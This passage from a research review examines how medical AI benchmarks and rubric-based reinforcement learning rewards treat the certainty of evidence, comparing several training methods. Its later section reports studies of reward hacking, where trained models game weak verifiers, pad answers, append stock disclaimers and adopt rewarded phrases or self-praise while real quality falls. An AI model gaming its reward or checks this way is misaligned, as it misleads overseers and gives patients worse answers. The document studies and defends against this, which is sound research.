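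Kaul and Khurshid give an example of how a model treats a single weak study. A 28-year-old woman has repeated attacks of pancreatitis and carries a variant of the cystic fibrosis gene. In the published case, ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, ended the attacks. The possible answers included "effective, with low certainty", which Kaul and Khurshid consider correct, and "ineffective". They had Google's Gemini check the answers against the drug's official label, as some benchmark developers have done. Gemini accepted "ineffective", because labels don't discuss unapproved uses.

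With the case report attached, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty". It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, so the report alone didn't determine its answer. The results held for two newer Gemini models. By GRADE's standards, even the preferred answer, "effective, with low certainty", is probably too strong. Low-certainty evidence supports "may be effective", and a case report would usually rate as very low.

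### Following a guideline's decision path

Cancer guidelines are often decision trees, in which test results and earlier treatments lead to a next step. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses 55 such trees for 17 cancers from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Language models wrote a patient story for each path through a tree, and the tested model had to choose the right one from all the endpoints in that tree. Experts rated 500 questions, and models trained or prompted to judge quality helped cut the total from 16,000 to 7,747.

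Of the 25 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, and the specialised medical models did poorly. Most of the medical models were built on old general models, so this doesn't show that medical training is harmful. Putting the decision tree in the prompt helped most models, and raised the weighted accuracy of one medical model, Meditron-70B, from 0.230 to 0.462. When Li and colleagues trained models further on the 55 trees and left the tree out of the prompt, most improved only slightly. Gumus's agents likewise did much better when they could read the review. For a guideline-anchored reward, both results favour training a policy to use a guideline it is given over training it to memorise one.

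Each MedGUIDE question has only one right answer and no place for an evidence grade. A model gets the same point whether the right step is supported by large trials or rests on expert opinion. Some of the questions may also be too easy. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the patient description includes the plan to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The model is then asked for the next step in consolidation therapy, and the right answer is arsenic trioxide.

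*GAPS* also starts from a guideline by the same cancer network, for lung cancer, but scores free-text answers. Its 92 questions range from recalling facts to reasoning where evidence is sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on recall and 0.45 on the hardest questions, where every other model scored below 0.35. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only seven questions at the hardest level and all the models date from 2025. Answers also met far more of the "must-have" criteria than of the "should-have" ones, which include qualifiers. Statements about the certainty of the evidence would often be qualifiers, and a rubric that treats them as optional gives a policy little incentive to include them.

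### What each kind of criterion can show

These evaluations would treat an answer that states a low-certainty finding as fact very differently:

| Evaluation | Reference for the score | Does the flat statement lose points? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians' opinion | If a criterion for that question asks for doubt |
| Med Evidence Bench | A passage in a dated source | If a criterion specifies the wording or lists the error |
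| MedEvidence | A Cochrane review's conclusion | Only if the review calls the effect uncertain or the evidence insufficient |
| MedGUIDE | The endpoint of a decision path | No |
| Gumus's benchmark | A Cochrane review's GRADE level | Yes |

Physicians can write criteria for things that no guideline grades, such as noticing an emergency or asking for a missing fact. They can also correct for what guidelines leave out. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. One of her drugs was causing the swelling, and a second, which she took to treat it, was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the first drug and reduced the second. OpenEvidence recommended raising the dose of the second, in an answer it described as guideline-directed. A physician who knew the case could write a criterion for spotting the side effect, but a criterion copied from the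 heart failure guideline would probably not cover it.

When a criterion is linked to its source, outsiders can check it, just as they can check a published grade. The link also lets a developer find every criterion that depends on an old version of a guideline, though Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested this with a real update.

However, a criterion can follow its source too closely. In 60 transcripts from Gumus's study, every answer discussed harms, but 38 lost the point for harms because the criterion required the particular finding in the Cochrane review. A policy trained on that criterion would learn to report the harm that the reviewers highlighted, which may not be the one that matters most to the patient.

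A criterion about sources can also be vague. Gumus's rubric takes off 4 points for citing an irrelevant source as support. One grader applied this penalty to 1% of a set of 169 answers and another to 43%, mainly because the rubric doesn't specify whether a relevant but indirect source counts as irrelevant. The difference on this criterion alone changed how the agents ranked. The two graders gave almost the same results on whether an answer's wording matched the evidence grade, where the rubric lists the words that belong to each level.

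## Training experiments with rubric, guideline and appraisal rewards

Gumus used evidence grades only to evaluate agents. Other researchers have trained medical models with rewards based on rubrics, published literature or the steps of evidence appraisal. Their experiments show how far such rewards can change what a model writes. None of the five training runs compared here scored answers against a published grade, although one team had used levels of evidence to gather its sources.

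### A rubric for each question

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on their 20,000 medical prompts with several different rewards. In the simplest, a language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric reward, the language model read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms over the simplest reward. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than a separate rubric for each question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so the trained model may have gained partly by learning what that grader tends to score highly.

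In a second experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
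| Rubric by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The language model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when it had a reference answer to work from, and about 4 points worse when it didn't. This suggests that who writes a rubric matters less than what information the writer has. A language model given the Cochrane table on flight stockings could probably write a criterion for each outcome's grade.

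The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric writer cover correctness, completeness, style, empathy and several other qualities, but don't mention evidence grades. One of the resulting rubrics, for a question about a man with dangerously acidic blood, has seven criteria. They cover the formula for a full dose of sodium bicarbonate, the arithmetic, the much smaller starting dose and the reason for starting small. An answer could meet all seven without indicating how good the evidence is that bicarbonate helps such patients.

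Gunjal and colleagues also varied the design of the rubrics. The full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Leaving out the pitfall criteria made no difference, and leaving out the labels that mark some criteria as more important raised the score to 38.8%. Such small differences could be noise, but they give little reason to expect much from evidence-weighted scoring, which acts only through the weights. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfall criteria didn't help because a rubric writer has to anticipate the model's typical mistakes. That should be easier for evidence grades, because Gumus has already found the typical mistake, wording that is too strong.

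### Criteria that fit many questions

Writing a separate rubric for every question is expensive, especially if physicians do it. *Health-SCORE* reduces the cost by reusing criteria. Its developers took HealthBench's criteria for tasks such as writing clinical notes, grouped those with similar meanings and condensed the groups into 29 general criteria. For each new prompt, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is and keeps the most relevant ones, 11.5 on average. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses a point for each undesirable one it meets, such as containing harmful advice. The reward is the average of these points over the selected criteria.

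The selection step matters a great deal. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on held-out HealthBench tasks when trained with selected criteria, but 0.051 when trained with all 29 at once. Training on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt gave a score of 0.321, and training on physicians' original rubrics gave results similar to those from the reusable criteria. All these scores were based on physicians' criteria rather than the 29 general ones, so the developers weren't testing the model on its own training reward.

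In one example, a user asked for notes about a child's ear infection in a standard clinical format. Before training, a larger Qwen model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum. After training, it kept to the facts in the notes, and its score on that task rose from −0.25 to 0.82.

That is fidelity to what the user wrote, which requires no knowledge of trials. The criterion that deals most directly with uncertainty fails an answer for being definitive when information is missing, as in HealthBench's headache example, so it concerns uncertainty about the patient.

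Some criteria also lost important context when the developers generalised them. Criterion 21 reads, in full, "The answer should provide a combination therapy." It presumably comes from cases in which two drugs were right. As a general criterion, it could reward adding a second drug wherever the selector rates drug combinations as relevant to the question. The selector does not check the evidence for the combination.

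A general criterion could still enforce a grade if the developer supplied the grade separately. For example, "The wording matches the certainty rating below" would work for thousands of questions, with a different rating filled in each time. The selector would omit this criterion when no review covers the question. This approach would offer the precision of a question-specific rubric without the work of writing one for each question.

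ClinAlign, another method from 2026, also uses reusable principles. According to *Health-SCORE*, it derives them from physician-verified preferences, then uses them to train models with GRPO and to revise answers. Evidence grades could affect these principles through the physicians' judgement, but an outsider couldn't tell without knowing what the physicians consulted.

### Separating a wrong claim from a missing one

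A yes-or-no criterion gives the same zero to an answer that omits the certainty of the evidence and one that misstates it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 if an answer covers the criterion correctly, 0 if it leaves the content out and −1 if it gets the content wrong. If a criterion reads "states that the evidence on leg swelling is of low certainty", an answer that never mentions certainty gets 0, and one that calls the evidence high-certainty gets −1.

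This changes when a policy should state a grade at all. If it has a probability $p$ of naming the right grade, stating one earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The expected reward for a guess is higher than the zero given for silence only if $p$ is above one half, the same threshold as in Reinforced Hesitation with a penalty of 1. Under yes-or-no scoring, a policy would learn to guess because a guess never scores worse than silence.

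It is less clear how the verifier would score "stockings reduce swelling" when the correct wording is "stockings may reduce swelling". The verifier gives −1 for errors such as fabrication, contradiction or reversal, but Zhu and colleagues specify that imprecise wording isn't automatically wrong, so a verifier could reasonably treat the missing "may" as imprecision. A developer who wanted to discourage overclaiming would have to list it among the errors.

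Three commercial models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and a fourth model keeps only those that all three support. The final rubric has at most ten of these, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness. In a review of only 17 questions, two medical experts rated 99.3% of these criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model.

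Requiring unanimity could easily remove evidence grades. If each model's output mentioned the certainty of the evidence for half of the questions, independently of the others, all three outputs would mention it for only one question in eight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity also can't remove an error that all three models share.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,166 prompts, 70% of them from the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues. They added one component at a time:

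| Training reward | HealthBench Hard | PubMedQA | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 | 76.4 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one model, yes or no | 23.6–26.0 | 71.6–72.6 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria from three models, yes or no | 32.7 | 64.8 | 45.3 |
| Three models, three scores | 36.4 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, with tie-breaking | 39.0 | 71.8 | 74.7 |

When all eight answers in a group have the same reward, GRPO has no training signal, so a judge breaks the tie by comparing the answers in pairs, in both orders. Training uses only the verdicts that are the same in both orders.

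The gains on HealthBench Hard are large, and the separate penalty for wrong content accounts for 3.7 points of them. PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, is the closest test in the table to a measure of how well a model reads evidence. Every trained version did worse on it than the starting model. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the decline. But nothing in the results suggests that models with better rubric scores are better at reading research.

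### Guidelines and literature as the source of a reward

Med-PRM (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, uses guidelines to check each step of a model's reasoning. The reward is therefore based on guidelines but, as with MedGUIDE's decision paths, may not reflect their grades. To also reward the model for stating the appropriate certainty, a developer would have to label each step with the grade behind the recommendation.

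Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, had access to such labels. They gathered 4,474 psychiatry articles, ranging from practice guidelines and systematic reviews to case reports, using the framework of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, which ranks evidence mainly by study design. GPT-5 wrote multiple-choice questions from the articles, with answers and variants of those answers aimed at particular scoring criteria. The researchers used the resulting 18,569 question-and-answer pairs to train a reward model to score other models' reasoning. Their training method, ClinMPO, uses this reward model.

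The reward is a simple sum:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j + s_{\text{clarity}} + s_{\text{organisation}}$$

Each $s_j$ is 2 if the answer handles one part of the clinical problem correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The five parts are the cause of the illness, its symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. Clarity and organisation each add or subtract 1, so the total lies between −2 and 12.

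The sum has no term for the level of evidence. A correct statement about treatment earns 2 points whether GPT-5 took the question from a systematic review or from a report on one patient. The reward model couldn't account for the difference even if a developer prompted it to, because its input includes the question, the options, the reference answer and the model's response, but not the source article's level of evidence.

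Adding the Oxford level to the input would be easy, since each question is linked to its article. This would be only a first step towards GRADE, because the level applies to one article and GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome. For GRADE, the developer would have to find the review or guideline that covers the question and use its rating.

The training data is another concern. Five experts reviewed a random tenth of it and found 83% of the items acceptable. Lin, Dai and colleagues also compared the finished reward model's preferences with those of three clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. Where both the model and the clinicians had a preference, they agreed in all 152 pairs on clarity and in 70 of 72 on organisation, but in only 147 of 205 (72%) on clinical accuracy. The larger weights on clinical accuracy don't make the model's scores for it more reliable.

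ClinMPO improved the models' answers. On 1,737 difficult psychiatric questions, each of which at least five of 13 language models had failed to answer correctly, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.3% to 32.4%. The average for 300 senior medical students was 30.9%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only choosing the right option, reached 31.0%, so ClinMPO's more elaborate reward produced 23 more correct answers. In a blinded comparison with the untrained model, clinicians found fewer clinical errors in the ClinMPO model's answers in 49% of cases and clearer writing in 64%.

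The clinicians' comments on one example raise a question about hedging. In it, a therapist feels hostile towards a client who reminds him of the wife he is divorcing, and the model has to choose what he should do. The untrained model wavered, wrote that it wasn't sure and overlooked the right option, which was to consult a colleague. The clinicians' criticism of its "internal hesitation" was fair, because the hesitation came from misreading the options.

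But the scoring rubric also deducts a point for "avoidable ambiguity", and the reward model might penalize a "may" that the evidence warrants. The pairs of warranted and unwarranted wording proposed in the section on reward models would be a good test of this. Lin, Dai and colleagues list explicit communication of uncertainty among the things clinical use would still require.

### FaithMed: a reward for each step

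Of these rewards, FaithMed is the most similar to the work of a systematic reviewer. Zhang and colleagues based it on five stages that doctors learn in evidence-based medicine:

- Ask: turn the patient's problem into a clear clinical question.
- Acquire: search for evidence that could answer it.
- Appraise: judge whether that evidence is relevant and supports the claim.
- Apply: relate the evidence to the patient.
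- Assess: review the reasoning and the decision.

In each turn, the policy writes out its reasoning and then either runs a search or gives its final answer. The search covers research abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and a collection of clinical guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues first designed 26 criteria with clinicians. To refine them, they collected 300 attempts at medical questions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and had a language model score every attempt on every criterion. They merged criteria whose scores were strongly correlated, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that the attempts met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

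Removing criteria that are almost never met makes sense for GRPO, which can't learn from a criterion that no answer meets. But it also limits the reward to things DeepSeek-R1 already did at least occasionally. If the model hardly ever checked whether a trial was blinded, this procedure would have deleted a criterion about blinding. A developer who wanted to keep such a criterion could first train the policy on worked examples of GRADE appraisal, so that some answers would meet it.

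The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each step only on the stages that apply to it. The first step counts towards Ask, a search towards Acquire, and the final answer towards Assess. Any step that follows retrieved evidence also counts towards Appraise and Apply. The training method then takes the step's score, called its process reward, and compares it with the scores of other steps that the policy took after seeing similar evidence, using the same formula by which GRPO compares whole answers. It adds the result, $A^{P}_{i,k}$ for step $k$ in attempt $i$, to the usual GRPO advantage for a correct final answer, $A^{O}_i$:

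$$A_{i,k} = A^{O}_i + \lambda A^{P}_{i,k}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.05. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a question end in the right answer, so that $A^{O}$ is +1 for those four and −1 for the others. A process reward two standard deviations above its group's mean adds $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ to a step's advantage. If the step belongs to an attempt with a wrong answer, its advantage is −0.9, and training still makes it less likely. When all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, $A^{O}$ is zero and only the process reward contributes to the advantage, so the quality of appraisal matters most on questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

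### What FaithMed improved

Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and measured their accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. The table shows the averages:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| With one process reward for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| With a process reward for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

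Scoring each step separately accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the whole attempt shares one process reward, a sensible first search can be penalised for a careless final answer. Similarly, if a policy trained on GRADE appraisal correctly lowers the rating by one level for imprecision but later misjudges risk of bias, a single score at the end would give little information about which step to change.

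The accuracy gains are weaker evidence for the value of appraisal than they first appear. For the larger model, more than half of the average gain over answer-only training came from MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations, which require finding the right formula and numbers but don't show whether a model can judge a body of trials. On the other six benchmarks, the larger model gained an average of 2.5 points, and its accuracy fell on one of them. The smaller model's gains were spread much more evenly.

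Appraisal scores rose a great deal. The larger model's score went from 26.1 before training to 48.5, level with DeepSeek-R1. It reached 36.4 when trained with one process reward for the whole attempt. Zhang and colleagues don't report the appraisal score of a model trained only on correct answers, so some of the 22-point rise might have occurred without any process reward.

Their ablation removed one stage at a time from the smaller model's reward, which helps to separate the stages' effects. Without the appraisal criteria, the model's appraisal score was 9.35 points lower, at about 35.6 instead of 44.9. That was still 12 points above the untrained model, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on rewarding appraisal directly. The other stages probably contributed, because several of their criteria also involve citing passages carefully.

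The scores depend on a judge model that nobody has compared with clinicians on these criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from the same company. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on appraisal and 0.45 on the final assessment, which includes the handling of uncertainty.

### What the fifteen criteria leave out

"Appraisal" means something narrower in FaithMed than it does in GRADE. The table pairs each thing a GRADE rater considers before rating evidence down with the nearest of the 15 criteria:

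| GRADE | Nearest FaithMed criterion |
|---|---|
| Study design (starting level) | None |
| Risk of bias | None |
| Inconsistency | Names a conflict between retrieved passages |
| Indirectness | Compares the patient with the people or setting in a passage |
| Imprecision | None |
| Publication bias | None |

Even the partial matches differ from GRADE. In the example for the conflict criterion, one passage recommends two tetanus doses during pregnancy and another recommends completing a three-dose course. These passages give conflicting advice, whereas inconsistency in GRADE means that study results conflict. A policy can also meet the criterion by naming the conflict, without assessing whether it makes the evidence less certain.

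The other two appraisal criteria require that claims match the passages they cite and that the policy states when its search hasn't answered the question. Both are worthwhile, but a policy could satisfy them by accurately citing the trials of flight stockings for leg swelling without mentioning the flaws that make their evidence low-certainty.

A criterion in the Apply stage rewards a policy for relying on the most direct or authoritative source. One of its examples is that, on vaccine schedules, CDC guidance should outweigh a general background article. That is reasonable, but since January 2026 the harder choice has been between the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics, and the criterion does not help with that choice.

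The criteria also don't check whether a source is out of date. Zhang and colleagues present an answer about a 12-year-old with leprosy and four skin patches as an example of good application. The trained model finds a rule that patients with so few patches need two drugs, applies it faithfully to the child and rejects a third drug as unsupported. But its source is out of date, because the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms of leprosy since 2018.

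The uncertainty criterion is FaithMed's closest equivalent to a reward for stated certainty. An answer meets it by including at least one explicit hedge, such as "evidence suggests", when the evidence is weak. GRADE's template uses that phrase for low certainty, but the criterion would accept it equally for moderate or very low certainty because it doesn't distinguish degrees of weakness. An answer fails if it shows no explicit uncertainty, and the definition of failure makes no exception for strong evidence. A policy that adds a hedge to every answer, like the constant hedge described earlier, would therefore avoid failing.

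The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this behaviour. Six of the seven are multiple-choice, and MedCalc-Bench requires a value such as a number or a date. A model that writes "treatment B may help" and one that writes "treatment B cures this" both get full marks if B is the right option.

### Adding a grade to these rewards

Existing methods can train models to follow rubrics closely, so an experiment on evidence grades wouldn't need a new training algorithm. A developer could train three copies of a small model, giving each the relevant Cochrane table with every question. The first would be scored with an ordinary medical rubric, the second with that rubric plus FaithMed's criterion for uncertainty, and the third with the ordinary rubric plus a criterion requiring wording that matches the published grade.

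The test should use new reviews, with equal numbers of claims at each of the four grades, so that a policy can't score well by always giving the same answer. If the second copy hedged equally often about high- and low-certainty evidence and the third did not, the improvement would come from the grade rather than from general caution. The developer should also repeat the test without the table, to find out whether the policy had learned to use a grade or only to copy one from the table.

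The five rewards differ in how much they would have to change for this:

| Reward | What it scores | Does an evidence grade affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues) | 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer | Only if the reference answer or the rubric writer happens to supply one |
| *Health-SCORE* | The most relevant of 29 general criteria | No; two criteria mention the latest guidelines, without their grades |
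| ConRub-Med (Zhu and colleagues) | Up to 12 criteria, each scored +1, 0 or −1 | Only if all three models propose a criterion that contains one |
| ClinMPO (Lin, Dai and colleagues) | Five parts of clinical accuracy, plus clarity and organisation | No; Oxford levels guided the choice of articles but aren't in the score |
| FaithMed (Zhang and colleagues) | The final answer, plus 15 criteria for the steps of reasoning | No; one criterion rewards a hedge when evidence is weak, whatever its grade |

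## Optimisation tests: how models game health rubrics

A higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better answer, because a rubric can rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor training target. When a model hasn't been trained on a rubric, its answers that mention the certainty of the evidence are probably more careful than those that don't, so a criterion for mentioning certainty helps to pick out good answers. But a model trained on that criterion can learn to add a stock sentence about certainty to every answer, which meets the criterion without making the answers any more careful. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

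The most detailed study of reward hacking with medical rubrics is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The paper distinguishes two causes. A verifier may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. A better verifier can fix only the first problem.

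### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and in each run a single verifier, either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong), supplied the reward. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics but did not affect training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

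Every 25 training steps, they tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts and looked for criteria that the training verifier passed now but had failed at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel judges mark the criterion as unmet. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three judges mark criteria worth 13 of those points as unmet, the rate is 65%.

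| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine under the weak verifier and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

Part of the rise could come from how the rate is defined. Once a policy stops making real improvements, most of the new credit will be verifier error, even if the verifier errs no more often than before. But answers also got worse on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Under the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.316. The weak verifier's scores kept rising to the end, so a developer watching only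 the training reward would have had no reason to stop.

### When the rubric is at fault

The strong verifier did not prevent a second kind of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with it and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

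| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It made more claims, and more of them were wrong.

A likely reason is the balance of the criteria. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of faults such as errors or inventions, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6%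 to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead, such as by overstating certainty.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of the criteria is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. The judges also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes, which somewhat favoured the untrained model. No clinician compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the clear verdicts.

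*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine across three training runs and tested a possible cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way, by adding up the points for each criterion. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation.

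The researchers blame the adding up, because a policy that misses the critical decision can make up the points with easy extras. Before any training, they edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation cost only 0.9. They then trained new models on the same medical criteria but changed how the points were combined:

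| Training reward | Score on physicians' consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with critical ones weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 |
| Criteria added up, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, each of which counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
| One overall rating against the whole list | 36.7 |

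Heavier weights did not help, which is another reason to expect little from evidence-weighted scoring. Grouping and overall ratings recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up scores explains only part of the loss. A language model produced these scores, though it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another.

### Verifier failures applied to a grade

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of failure. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. They did not look at evidence grades separately, so the examples in this table are inferences about how each failure would affect a criterion for the grade:

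| Failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that could wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | States that certainty about swelling is low because the researchers measured it without blinding | "The evidence on swelling is of low certainty." |
| The verifier treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that the evidence on swelling is of low certainty | "Some travellers like stockings, so you could see whether they suit you." |
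| The verifier accepts something similar | 29.4% | States that the certainty is very low | "There are limited data on this remedy." |

If the verifier passed the first answer, a policy could learn to name grades without learning what they are based on. The second answer is tentative but makes no statement about the trials, so a policy could earn the points by sounding unsure. "Limited data" could describe evidence of low or very low certainty, and giving full credit for the phrase provides no training signal to distinguish the two.

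Clearer instructions may not prevent these errors, because the verifiers were already told to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting the first criterion into a grade and a reason would make each part easier to check, but a policy could then earn points for the grade alone. A developer could avoid this by having the verifier judge the two parts separately and a program award the points only if both pass.

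In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how often verifiers give credit for content that isn't there. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it, leaving the generic statements in place. As verifiers, GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%.

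A developer could run this test on a grade criterion before training by deleting "low-certainty evidence suggests" from answers and checking how many still pass the verifier. If almost as many pass as before, the criterion will provide almost no training signal.

### How a hedge becomes a disclaimer

A policy can game a criterion that any hedge satisfies, like FaithMed's for uncertainty, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Training reinforces the hedge where the evidence is weak and nothing discourages it elsewhere, so the policy can earn the points by ending every answer with something like "more research is needed, so ask your doctor". Patients would then see the same sentence after advice about a proven vaccine and an untested herb, and it wouldn't help them tell how strong the evidence is for either.

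In the Scale AI study, the share of disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any kind of criterion. The figure covers only prompts whose rubrics asked for a disclaimer, so it doesn't show whether the policy also added disclaimers where they were useless. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern from 2022, when too much training on general safety principles led to boilerplate language.

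Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give more direct evidence that policies pick up rewarded phrases. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a preselected feature. Training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the policy learned to use those words and scored 44.4. With a bonus for praising its own answer, it scored 36.1, worse than before training.

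Policies also tended to discover a bonus sooner when good answers often contained the rewarded feature. Good medical answers probably often contain hedges, so a policy might learn to overuse them early in training.

To stop this, a reward needs penalties for both overstating and understating the certainty. Take 100 claims, 25 at each GRADE level, and a penalty of 1 point for each claim with the wrong wording:

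| What the policy writes | Points lost if only overstatement counts | Points lost if only understatement counts | Points lost if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reduces" | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Always "probably reduces" | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Always "may reduce" | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Always "the evidence is very uncertain" | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| The wording that matches each grade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy can avoid every loss by giving the same answer each time if only one of the penalties applies, but it has to match the wording to the grade when both do. The four constant answers tie because each grade is equally common here. If some grades were more common than others, the constant hedge from the theory section would again have an advantage.

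A developer might reasonably decide that overstatement does more harm than understatement and double its penalty. Matching the evidence grade would still lose no points, but always writing "very uncertain" would lose 75, and any other constant answer would lose between 100 and 150. A policy that can't distinguish the grades would therefore drift towards "very uncertain".

### Defences and their results

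Stronger verifiers have the clearest results. In medicine, the strong verifier lowered the exploitation rate and reduced the drop in overall quality from about 2.3 points to about 1 on the seven-point scale. Cost limits their use because a verifier has to check every answer the policy generates in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge only for periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much as the training verifier.

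Fan and Yoon instead had the verifier score separately, for each criterion, whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counted. For open-ended questions, they also had a small language model read the answer and take a fixed multiple-choice quiz on its contents. Their full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Without the checks for content and support, the score was 1.2 points lower. They trained each version only once.

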